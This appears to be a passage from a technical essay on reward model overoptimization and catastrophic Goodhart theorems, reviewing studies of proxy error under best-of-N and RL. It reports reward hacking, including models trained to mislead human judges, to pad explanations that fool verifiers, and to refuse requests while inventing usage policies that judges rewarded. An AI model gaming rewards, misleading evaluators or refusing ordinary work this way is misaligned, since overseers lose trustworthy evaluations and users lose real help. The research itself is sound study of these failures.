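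One reader of the catastrophic Goodhart theorems objected that this model rules out pure efficiency gains. For example, someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason can move to the bed and be better off in every way, and helping two sides avoid a war need not require sacrificing anything people value. Another reader replied that the model only makes every improvement involve some loss, which still allows gains that are large relative to that loss.

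The reply is right about the model, whose starting point can lie well inside the feasible set. In the table, for example, true value rises by 3.6 before anything has to be given up. Sleeping on the floor would be such a starting point. But the objection still matters for the conclusion, because a world that starts with enough waste can end up better off even after the system has driven every omitted attribute to its minimum.

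Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where true value is x + y and the proxy is x. Neither attribute can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximizing the proxy always ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which raises true value from a start at (2, 2) but lowers it from a start at (3, 3). The main theorem's condition holds in both cases, so it alone doesn't show that optimizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes any true value with a lower limit.

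His alternative condition is that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. If this condition holds and the process settles, it ends in a worse state than it began in. This is a more useful test because it depends on whether the world already has a reasonable amount of something essential that the proxy ignores.

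A fixed joint distribution can represent this mechanism if the base policy already produces the extreme trade-offs. Suppose the policy sampled every feasible state of the platform equally often. Average true value would peak at 16.0 for states with a score of 12.5 and fall to 14.1 for those with the highest score. That is still above the overall average of 13.6, so even the strictest selection would do no harm. If the policy only produced states with resources to spare, its outputs would show no trade-off, and a theorem about them would not cover the later decline.

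Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the decline. If the proxy counts the attributes where an extra unit of resources currently adds the most true value, and the system wastes nothing, small increases in the proxy raise true value. People can then update the proxy as conditions change. Neth points out that this requires measuring the attributes people left out of the proxy, often because they couldn't measure them.

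### Outputs the base policy almost never produces

Threshold selection, best-of-N and the KL-penalized optimum all reweight outcomes that the base policy already produces. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy step by step towards higher scores, can also reach outcomes that no feasible amount of sampling would have found, because each adjustment changes which outputs are common and the next adjustment starts from the changed policy.

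Suppose a trick that exploits the reward model has ten elements, each of which independently appears in 1% of the base policy's outputs. All ten appear together once in 10²⁰ outputs, so best-of-a-million sampling would almost certainly miss the trick. But if each element raises the score a little on its own, training can find one within about a hundred samples, make it common, and then repeat the process with another. A policy that always uses the full trick has a KL divergence of about 46 nats from the base policy, so a strong KL penalty would prevent it, but a weak one might not.

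A system trained on an expert's ratings might also learn to write the manipulative research proposals that the reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* worried about. Data on how well the expert judged ordinary proposals wouldn't predict this failure.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the joint distribution of X and V under the base policy formally includes these proposals. But a developer can't learn anything about them from a sample of ordinary outputs. The regression curve is also unreliable, because training may find only the manipulative proposals at a given score, not the honest ones. If the base policy can't produce an outcome, any policy that does produce it has infinite KL divergence from the base policy, and the theorems don't apply.

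Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy allows for this, because the proxy and true reward can differ by any amount in situations the base policy never encounters. In all five of their tasks, the correlation between the two broke down when they optimized the proxy without a penalty.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found something similar with human judges. On a question-answering task, people's evaluations were wrong 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% afterwards. On a programming task, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People approved more answers after training on both tasks, but the share of correct answers barely rose, so wrong answers had become more convincing.

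Automated judges fail in the same way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller language models to imitate a large one, gpt-oss-120b, whose scores served as the gold reward. They then used the smaller models as judges in training. Some judges reasoned at length before scoring an answer, and others scored it directly. After fine-tuning, the two kinds agreed with the large model almost equally well on existing answers.

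During training with judges that scored directly, the proxy score rose while the gold reward eventually fell. With reasoning judges, the gold reward also rose to a high level, partly because the trained models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare the refusal appropriate. The large model gave these answers high scores, even though its instructions included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. One small model trained with a reasoning judge won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

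Agreement on existing answers didn't show which judges would stay reliable in training. The gold reward also failed, so anyone who treated it as the true utility V would have wrongly concluded that the proxy had worked well.

### Experiments that tracked true reward during training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of a fallible gold reward by using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter language model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, and names the features of the situation that mattered. The true reward is highest when the model names all the relevant features and no others.

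One proxy checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. In 150 training steps, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three would have been enough. The proxy score ended at 0.94, while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87. In all ten replication runs, training on the proxy led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward. The size of the gap varied, but it exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs.

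Other errors in the proxy did little or no damage. For example, when the checker couldn't tell closely related features apart, true reward still rose to between 0.81 and 0.84. That proxy ranked most explanations correctly.

The proxy's error on any given explanation never changed during training. Only the mix of explanations changed, so a fixed joint distribution can represent the result if it includes enough padded explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their proxies on such a collection before any training. The proxy that the model later exploited preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. This error rate, together with the direction of each proxy's errors and a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would occur. The test worked because the researchers had deliberately written padded explanations, and it is difficult to write the right examples when nobody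 knows what kind of explanations training will favor.

According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model trained on the base policy's outputs scores those outputs well but becomes inaccurate as the policy changes, and even unlimited data from the base policy may not solve the problem. The proposed correction gives more weight to training examples that the new policy would be likely to produce, so it can help only where the two policies' outputs overlap.

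Larger reward models may stay accurate for longer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reward models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters were about equally accurate on a summarization task before training, but the smaller one lost accuracy much faster as the policy changed.

Sometimes the proxy and true reward become unrelated. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training on legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of the answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed flat, and their correlation during training stayed close to zero. This looks like the outcome of Theorem 5, with a rising score and no gain in true value. But it came from a shift in the surface features of the answers as a whole, which continued until the answers reached the maximum length, rather than from a few outputs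 with enormous errors.

Training doesn't always break the relationship. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, although the judge had not been calibrated on that policy's answers. The result is encouraging, but the optimization was mild, because 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training were all correct or all incorrect and so gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

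### Feedback

A system in use can also change the people whose reactions determine its score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated this with a recommender that shows a user one item per round for 100 rounds. The items and the user's preference are all numbers. The user says whether the next item should be higher or lower, and the recommender adjusts. The candidate recommenders differ only in the size of their adjustments.

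The items also change what the user wants. If p is the original preference and x₁, x₂ and so on are the items, the preference after t rounds is

( n · p + x₁ + … + x_t ) / ( n + t ).

The original preference counts as much as n past items. The true value V uses n = 5, so by the last round the original preference makes up about 5% of what the user wants. The proxy uses n = 50, which makes that share 33%. The proxy therefore underestimates how much the recommender influences the user, but is otherwise correct.

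Across 100,000 random candidates, the proxy and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate had a true score of 56,539, but the candidate with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986. If the two scores had been jointly normal with the same correlation, the true score of the candidate with the highest proxy score would have been about 3.5 standard deviations above average.

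Part of the contrast may come from how the simulation measures satisfaction. An item that exactly matches the user's current preference earns 100,000 points, and one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100, so a small error in predicting the preference can sharply lower the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider the example compelling evidence about real systems. The formula also compares items with the user's current preference rather than her original one, so she can count as satisfied even in the "true" score after the recommender has changed what she wants.

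A fixed joint distribution can represent this simulation despite the feedback, because the feedback takes place within each candidate's 100 rounds. Each candidate's proxy score and true score depend only on that candidate, and choosing the highest proxy score is ordinary best-of-N selection. The feedback helps explain why the errors are large and seem to be heavy-tailed, but it doesn't change the distribution from which the developer selects.

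That works because the outcomes are whole recommenders. If each outcome were a single item, its true value would depend on what else the user had seen. Showing one kind of item more or less often would then change the value of the others, so there would be no fixed joint distribution of X and V to reweight. The same problem arises when many developers optimize for the same measure, because the people who supply the ratings may respond to all of their systems at once.

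Developers can also improve the proxy by collecting new judgments on the trained policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model to them. The proxy changes in each round, so each round has its own joint distribution of proxy error and true utility. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank from one round to the next as the reward models came closer to the gold reward. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared.

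## Measuring the dependence in reward models

Most of the examples so far use an assumed joint distribution of proxy error and true value. A developer with a real reward model has to estimate that distribution from outputs that have both a proxy score and a gold reward. Nobody seems to have published a full estimate. The existing evidence consists of curves of gold reward against the amount of optimization, tests of the proxy's tail, and a few comparisons at high scores.

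### What to estimate

The regression curve is the easiest part. The developer sorts the outputs for each prompt by proxy score and averages the gold reward among outputs of the same rank. As Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out, this curve fixes the result of best-of-N selection at every N. Let Q(q) be the average gold reward at score quantile q. The highest of N random scores lies at quantile q with density N · q^(N−1), so the expected gold reward is

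∫ Q(q) · N · q^(N−1) dq, taken from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the chosen outputs quickly concentrate among the highest scores. At N = 64, 47% of them come from the top 1% of scores.

To explain the curve's shape, the developer needs the distribution of the error at each level of gold reward. Among outputs with the same gold reward, the error and the proxy score differ only by a constant, so she can group outputs by gold reward and compare the spread of proxy scores in each group and the share that passes a high threshold. These shares estimate the conditional tail, which determines the result of threshold selection. The groups have to be narrow, because differences in gold reward within a group add to the spread of its scores. Narrow groups are hardest to form at the extremes of gold reward, where outputs are scarce.

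She then needs to make both estimates again for the trained policy's outputs. If training only reweighted outputs by score, the average gold reward at each proxy score would stay the same. A drop in that average at a given score means that training has also changed the mix of outputs with that score.

### What an overall correlation misses

Suppose the proxy score and V are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.70. Now suppose we change the proxy so that the 1% of outputs with the highest scores are no better than random ones.

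| Proxy | Correlation with V | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.70 | 1.08 | 2.27 |
| Top 1% of scores uninformative | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The damage hardly changes the correlation, but it removes the whole gain from strong selection.

Most evaluations of reward models instead report overall accuracy, which is how often the model prefers the better of two answers. The evidence is mixed on how well accuracy predicts results when the model is used for selection or training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average scores on that benchmark and their results in best-of-N selection. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found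 only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the trained policy.

Even with a strong correlation across reward models, a developer couldn't predict the N at which her own model will start to fail. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, where errors were larger for worse outputs, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet the results of best-of-N selection still began to decline. On real reward models, however, accuracy predicted where a cap on N would help about as well as their measure of the top of the curve did, so accuracy is still useful, though incomplete.

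### The founding experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the problem measurable by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

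In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted

- best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d);
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of divergence, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data raised gold scores and reduced the decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

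If the gold score and an independent error are both normal, the gold gain is roughly proportional to d, which matches the α term. The β term can be read as measuring the departure from that case. Gao and colleagues noted that with independent normal noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy, so either the noise was distributed differently or another mechanism was at work. They expected the main cause to be extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on.

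They also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### From light tails to dependence

Two years later, Kwa and colleagues tried to work out which explanation was right by examining the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, generate 16,000 short texts and scored those with Starling. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one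 outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring inputs with an algorithm designed to find prompts that break a model's safeguards. The best input scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would produce it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats. The search did not find the very large gains at small KL divergence described in Theorem 1.

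They suggest, based on these light tails, that dependence between error and true value explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. In a footnote, they allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

Inferring light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores is reasonable, provided V is light-tailed in both directions. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments add heavy tails artificially. But a sample of 16,000 is small for this purpose. Even if it contains no gross errors, they could still occur in up to one in 5,300 outputs (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

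Light-tailed, independent error can cause a decline if it isn't log-concave, which is another problem for the suggestion. This couldn't happen if proxy scores were exactly normal. By a theorem of Harald Cramér, if the sum of two independent variables is exactly normal, both variables are normal. Independent error would then be normal and therefore log-concave, so the expected gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose. Real scores are at best approximately normal, however, and a gross error too rare to show up in a histogram is enough to make the expected gold score fall.

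Dependence is therefore a plausible explanation for the decline, but this inference relies on tails measured in one set of reward models and overoptimization observed in another.

### What a falling curve can rule out

The curves of gold reward against n allow a more direct test, because best-of-n selection uses only the proxy score. With gold reward as V, the earlier results on independent error give these conclusions.

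| Gold reward as n grows | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Nothing about larger n | Independence and many kinds of dependence |
| Falls from a peak but stays above the base level | Independent error with a log-concave density; a calibrated score | Independent heavy-tailed error, independent error with rare gross errors, dependence |
| Falls below the base level | Independent error of any kind | Dependence in which worse outputs are likelier to get high scores |

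The second row rules out a calibrated score, because the regression curve of a calibrated score never falls. The conclusions in the last two rows also hold for any increasing rescaling of the score, because best-of-n selection depends only on how the proxy ranks outputs. They also hold when results are averaged over prompts. If the error were independent of true utility within every prompt, gold reward couldn't fall below the base level for any prompt, so the average couldn't either.

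Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results therefore rule out an error that is both independent and log-concave. Whether they rule out every independent error depends on how far the gold score fell. Their best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base level at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The largest n they tried corresponds to about 10 nats, so the fitted curve returns to the base level within that range only if the gold score peaked by 2.5 nats, or about n = 32. For reinforcement learning, their formula returns to the base level at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of the peak.

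If the formula holds beyond the measured range, any β above zero means that the gold score eventually drops below the base level, which would refute independence for every proxy. Independent heavy-tailed error instead produces a curve that falls towards the base level without crossing it, and the two curves can look alike over a limited range.

True reward can also decline and then rise again as N grows. In the earlier example, V is standard normal and one output in ten has an error of 10, whatever its quality. Average V rises to 0.74 at N = 6, dips to 0.68 at N = 15 and climbs to 1.5 by N = 100. This contradicts a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which states that true reward under best-of-N either changes in one direction or has a single turning point. The theorem requires true reward to be bounded, but cutting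 V off at ±5 to meet that requirement makes no visible difference. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker version that holds, in which the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than the regression curve. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe only if the regression curve has a single peak.

### Comparisons at high scores

Gui and colleagues' study of real reward models comes closest to measuring the dependence directly. They used public data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, with 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming. A program or an answer key determines whether each response is correct, so the gold reward is 0 or 1 and doesn't require a second reward model. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the curve were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation.

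With a gold reward of 0 or 1, the regression curve is a direct comparison of two conditional distributions. If a share p of responses is correct, and correct and incorrect responses receive the score u with densities g₁(u) and g₀(u), then

r(u) = p · g₁(u) / ( p · g₁(u) + (1 − p) · g₀(u) ).

The curve drops below p at exactly those scores that incorrect responses are more likely than correct ones to get. If the error were independent, this could happen at some scores, but not at every score above a threshold.

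Gui and colleagues found such a case in a second experiment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, wrote 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline in the share of correct answers as N grew. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers to the MATH-500 set, that share peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256 (95% interval: 3 to 9 points). Without the question, answers in the top 1% of scores were correct 3.1 points less often than average, compared with 5.4 points more often when the question was included.

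If that estimate of −3.1 points is right, Tulu's error depended on correctness, though in an artificial setting. The failure largely disappeared when the input kept a place for the question but masked its content, so the unfamiliar format seems to have mattered more than the missing information.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and tested each proxy on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest gold gain over all values of N grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training runs and one in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but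 growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the comparison labels, and when they reweighted responses by e^(U/β) instead of picking the best.

Their theoretical model explains the slow growth. Gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them only through comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected best of k normal draws exceeds the average by no more than σ√(2 log k), so making ten times as many comparisons raises this limit only slightly. But the proxy in their proof is calibrated, because it is the average gold reward given the comparison data. The model can therefore explain the height of the peak but not a decline after it.

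Noisy labels can make the decline start at a much smaller N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and co-authors in which 25% of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree. Best-of-N selection got worse once N exceeded 16.

The rubric study by Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately a language model could grade pairs of responses against a rubric at two levels of response quality. Another model, GPT-4.1, served as the gold judge. The rubric agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Refining the rubrics with four pairs of great answers raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%, and using more varied pairs raised it to 47.9%.

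Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, and good responses often satisfy the same criteria, so some of the counted errors may be ties rather than cases where the rubric preferred the worse response. The figures also don't establish that errors are larger for better responses. Two strong responses may be closer in quality, and an error of constant size would then reverse their order more often. Separating these explanations would require comparing pairs with the same gap in gold reward at both levels.

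None of these studies reports how the spread or the upper tail of the error changes with gold reward. Aouad and colleagues already have the data for such an analysis. They have about a million responses with both proxy and gold scores, and about 1,050 of these responses are in the top 0.1% of proxy scores for their prompt. If gold reward made no difference to the chance of such a high proxy score, each tenth of the responses, ranked by gold reward within their prompt, would contain about 105 of the 1,050, and a tenth with twice as many would stand out clearly.

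### When the gold reward is wrong

A gold reward that comes from a model has its own errors, and the proxy may share them. Suppose the gold reward is V + S and the proxy is V + S + W, where V is true value, S is an error the two models share, such as a preference for long answers, and W is the proxy's own error. If V, S and W are independent standard normals, the top 1% of outputs ranked by the proxy gain 3.1 in gold reward but only 1.5 in true value. If S is heavy-tailed, strong selection can raise the gold reward without limit while true value returns to its base level, and the measured error, W, looks harmless throughout.

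Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not transfer to real settings. Their proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so the gap between proxy and gold model excludes any errors in those labels. Zhang and colleagues' rubrics have a similar problem, since GPT-4.1 both wrote them and judged the results. The study of reasoning judges showed that exploits that work on a small model can also work on the large gold model meant to check it. Verified rewards avoid shared errors of judgment, but only on tasks where a program can check the answer, and only to the extent that its tests are complete.

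Gold errors that are unrelated to the proxy are less damaging, depending on what the developer estimates. If the gold reward is V + Y, its average at proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] + E[Y | U = u].

The second term is zero if Y averages zero at every score, so noisy gold rewards still give the right regression curve. But the noise distorts the measured error at each gold level, just as noise in payroll records can distort the measured errors in earnings surveys.

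### Arbitrary scales

Reward models' scores have an arbitrary scale, so anyone who measures the error has to choose one. Gao and colleagues gave the gold scores unit variance and rescaled the proxies to fit a validation set. Aouad and colleagues divided each proxy's scores by their own standard deviation. The choice of scale can change the measured dependence between the error and the gold reward. The table illustrates this with a proxy whose correlation with a gold reward of unit variance is 0.7.

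| Scale of the proxy | Standard deviation of the proxy | Correlation of error with gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated by a straight line | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Same variance as the gold reward | 1.00 | −0.39 |
| Average score rises one for one with gold reward | 1.43 | 0 |

All three rows describe the same proxy, which ranks outputs identically in each. A correlation between error and gold reward is therefore uninformative unless the scale is also reported. The regression curve against score rank avoids this problem. Comparing the spread of scores between gold levels also avoids it if the rescaling is linear, because multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the ratios between spreads unchanged.

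Pooling prompts is similarly misleading. If a reward model gives high scores to every answer to an easy question, proxy and gold reward can be strongly correlated overall even though the proxy can't tell good answers to the same question from bad ones. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the dependence must also be estimated within each prompt.

### Too few outputs at the top

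Small pools can't reveal rare failures. Gui and colleagues show that if two regression curves differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-N results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of possible rewards. For a defect in the top 0.1%, that limit is 3% of the range at N = 32 but 63% at N = 1,000. The rarity of failures among pools of 32 responses is therefore reassuring for mild selection, at about 2.5 nats, but is almost no evidence about the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached. No pool can guarantee that the best-of-N result keeps rising when N exceeds the pool's size.

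Noise also makes declines look more common than they are. The highest point of a noisy but flat curve is high partly by luck, so later points will tend to be lower. Gui and colleagues allow for this by requiring a confidence interval that covers every possible location of the peak. They also choose the cap on N using half of the data and test it on the other half.

### From the base policy to the trained one

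Even a perfect estimate of the dependence under the base policy may not predict what happens in training. If proxy scores are normally distributed and training raises the average by four standard deviations, only about one base-policy output in 32,000 scores as high as the trained policy's average, so base-policy samples provide little data at the scores training reaches.

Gao and colleagues' results are mixed on how well the relationship between proxy score and gold score in the base policy's outputs carries over to the trained policy. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection gave similar curves, which suggests that the base policy's outputs were a fair guide to the trained policy's. But reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the base policy to reach the same proxy score, and some of the extra divergence may have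 come from changes in which answers appeared at a given score. The test for independence in the second table is therefore safe for best-of-n selection but not for reinforcement learning.

Training can also be sensitive to errors at proxy scores far below the top. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which includes the method Gao and colleagues used. If a bad output's proxy score is above the current average but below the best output's, best-of-N selection with a large N will pass over it, but a policy that learns step by step can linger near that output, which slows the rise in true reward. A developer who plans to train on a reward model therefore needs to know the error at middling scores as well as at the top.

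## How much the theorems support the case for AI catastrophe

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa apply their threshold theorems to a plan in which AI systems that nobody yet trusts write AI safety research and human experts rate it. Their simple model of the plan is to draw random strings of 10,000 bits and keep only those with very high ratings. If the experts' errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the strings that pass a very high threshold are on average no better than strings picked at random.

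A pile of worthless documents isn't a catastrophe. To conclude from the theorems that advanced AI could cause one, we need an argument along these lines:

1. Developers will create powerful AI systems by optimizing a proxy for what people want.
2. The proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.
3. Very large errors are either unrelated to true value or more common among worse outcomes.
4. Optimization is strong enough to bring the average true value close to its limit.
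5. That limit, which is the base policy's average or something lower, is a disaster.

The theorems address only the step from the first four premises to the value of the limit, so the premises need support from elsewhere. Corollary 1 does not need the third premise, but the case for catastrophe then depends on whether training settles on policies very close to the base policy, and nobody has shown that it usually does.

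If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 33% chance that all five were true. That figure wouldn't be an estimate of the risk from AI, because the premises probably aren't independent and AI could cause a catastrophe in ways this argument doesn't cover.

### Training on a proxy

Few people dispute that developers train AI systems on proxies, since nobody can write down everything people want. The claim that training resembles threshold selection is more controversial. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the default assumption that training a system on human feedback is like keeping the outputs with the highest ratings. A co-author replied that training does favour some solutions over others, but that developers would have to engineer it to favour true value over error. Their null hypothesis was that training does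 about as well as selection, because Gao and colleagues had found similar patterns of overoptimization with both.

Training could also do worse than selection. Another reader gave the example of people who mark down safety research if a machine wrote it. A machine whose papers still get top ratings must be making up for the penalty somehow. Its papers are then probably quite different from human papers with the same ratings, so the quality of the human papers is a poor guide to the quality of the machine's.

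Training a system to optimize a proxy doesn't necessarily make that proxy the system's goal. Many arguments for AI catastrophe concern a system that has its own goals and behaves well until it can seize power. In the 2024 post on KL penalties, Kwa and his co-authors distinguish this scenario from catastrophic Goodhart. The policies in Corollary 1 need no goals and no understanding of their situation. They produce extreme outputs at some low rate, regardless of when an attempt to seize power would succeed. The theorems therefore neither support nor weaken arguments about systems that deceive their developers.

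### Heavy-tailed errors

The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed scores, but in comments under the 2024 post, Kwa said he expected errors to be heavy-tailed by default, with heavier tails than true value. He pointed out that Goodhart's law is very common in the real world, where most things work only because people notice when a metric stops tracking what they care about and improve it. AI systems in training also often find exploits with very high scores. He allowed that errors might be smaller than true value if the reward model were as capable as the policy and developers kept updating it.

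These observations show that large errors occur, but not how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, which the theorems depend on.

Many scores also have an upper limit, in which case neither Theorem 5 nor Corollary 1 applies. Suppose a program passes or fails each of a system's answers. On an easy task, the system solves the problem in 20% of attempts and fools the checker in 0.1%, so 99.5% of the answers that pass are correct. On a hard task, it solves the problem in only 0.01% of attempts and still fools the checker in 0.1%, so only 9% of the answers that pass are correct.

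The errors in this example can't be heavy-tailed, but they depend on true value, because only wrong answers are scored too high. If the dependence is harmful enough, the argument works without heavy tails. The example also suggests that proxies may fail more often as developers set harder tasks, since correct answers become rarer while tricks that fool the checker may not.

Heavy tails can make a problem easier to detect. A reader of the 2024 post observed that if rare outputs score high enough to change the whole policy, developers should easily spot them as outliers during training. The reply called this a fair criticism, and the post, which had described such behaviour as impossible to detect, now describes it as difficult to detect. The reply still raised the worry that future training methods might hide these outliers from people, but it gave no particular evidence that the field was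 moving that way.

### The critics on dependence

Most criticism of the threshold theorems concerns the third premise. The LessWrong reviewer who doubted that manipulation behaves like independent noise praised the post for applying real mathematics to the problem, but found its assumptions "too toyish for most applications". The reviewer also suggested a more realistic model of optimization. In this model, the optimizer doesn't select on the proxy U directly. It learns an approximation F of the proxy and optimizes that, so the total error is

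F − V = (F − U) + (U − V).

The reviewer noted that the gap between F and U might add a Goodhart effect of its own. The gap could also make the total error F − V depend on true value. Even if the proxy's error U − V were independent of true value, the optimizer's error F − U might be larger for unusual outcomes, including very good and very bad ones.

rotatingpaguro criticized the post's practical advice. It concerns plans in which an AI system generates ideas and something else evaluates them. Developers should either have reason to believe that the evaluator's errors are light-tailed, or have a story about why dependence or the biases of training work in their favour. rotatingpaguro considered this literally correct but "almost a null advice". If independence is a bad assumption, developers need the story about dependence whatever the tails are like, and the theorems don't provide one.

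In the same discussion, rotatingpaguro described a situation in which independent errors would make sense. A complex system responds approximately linearly to small disturbances, so its errors add up and tend towards a normal distribution, and with enough analysis one can usually account for everything in them that relates to the quantity of interest. But strong optimization isn't a small disturbance, so this justification fails in the situation the theorems are about. Drake Thomas replied that similar results probably hold under much weaker assumptions, and rotatingpaguro answered that one would still have to ask when and why any weaker condition holds in practice.

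This criticism is logically sound, because light-tailed errors aren't enough on their own. Strong selection can still leave almost only bad outcomes if their errors are larger. But "almost null" is too harsh, because a developer who follows the advice has to explain why very large errors don't favour bad outcomes, and can test that explanation by checking high-scoring outputs.

A commenter under the 2024 post drew the more sweeping conclusion that we can predict "effectively nothing without independence" and can therefore justify almost any outcome, from catastrophe to improvement. The commenter based this on Kwa's explanation that, under a KL penalty, the result could be anything if error and true value are both heavy-tailed.

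This is right about the case they were discussing, but not in general. When true value is light-tailed and the score is heavy-tailed, Corollary 1 holds under any dependence between error and true value. Where dependence does matter, one can still derive the result for any particular joint distribution of the two, as Majka and El-Mhamdi did without assuming independence. But nobody knows which joint distribution describes a real proxy.

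In that exchange, Kwa predicted that expected true value would depend mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high errors are. He didn't expect much good from an AI system that creates some random outcome whose value people overestimated by ten trillion points, and he concluded that developers shouldn't train AI systems to maximize a fixed, heavy-tailed reward. His view of such outcomes is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.

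### How much selection the limit requires

Whether optimization can reach the limit in practice depends on the size of the errors as well as their tail. Suppose V has mean zero and a light tail, and the error is independent of V with a tail that falls like x^(−α). At a high threshold t, the chance that an outcome with true value v passes is proportional to

(t − v)^(−α) ≈ t^(−α) · (1 + αv/t).

Weighting V by this factor gives

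E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ α · Var(V) / t.

The gain over the base policy therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

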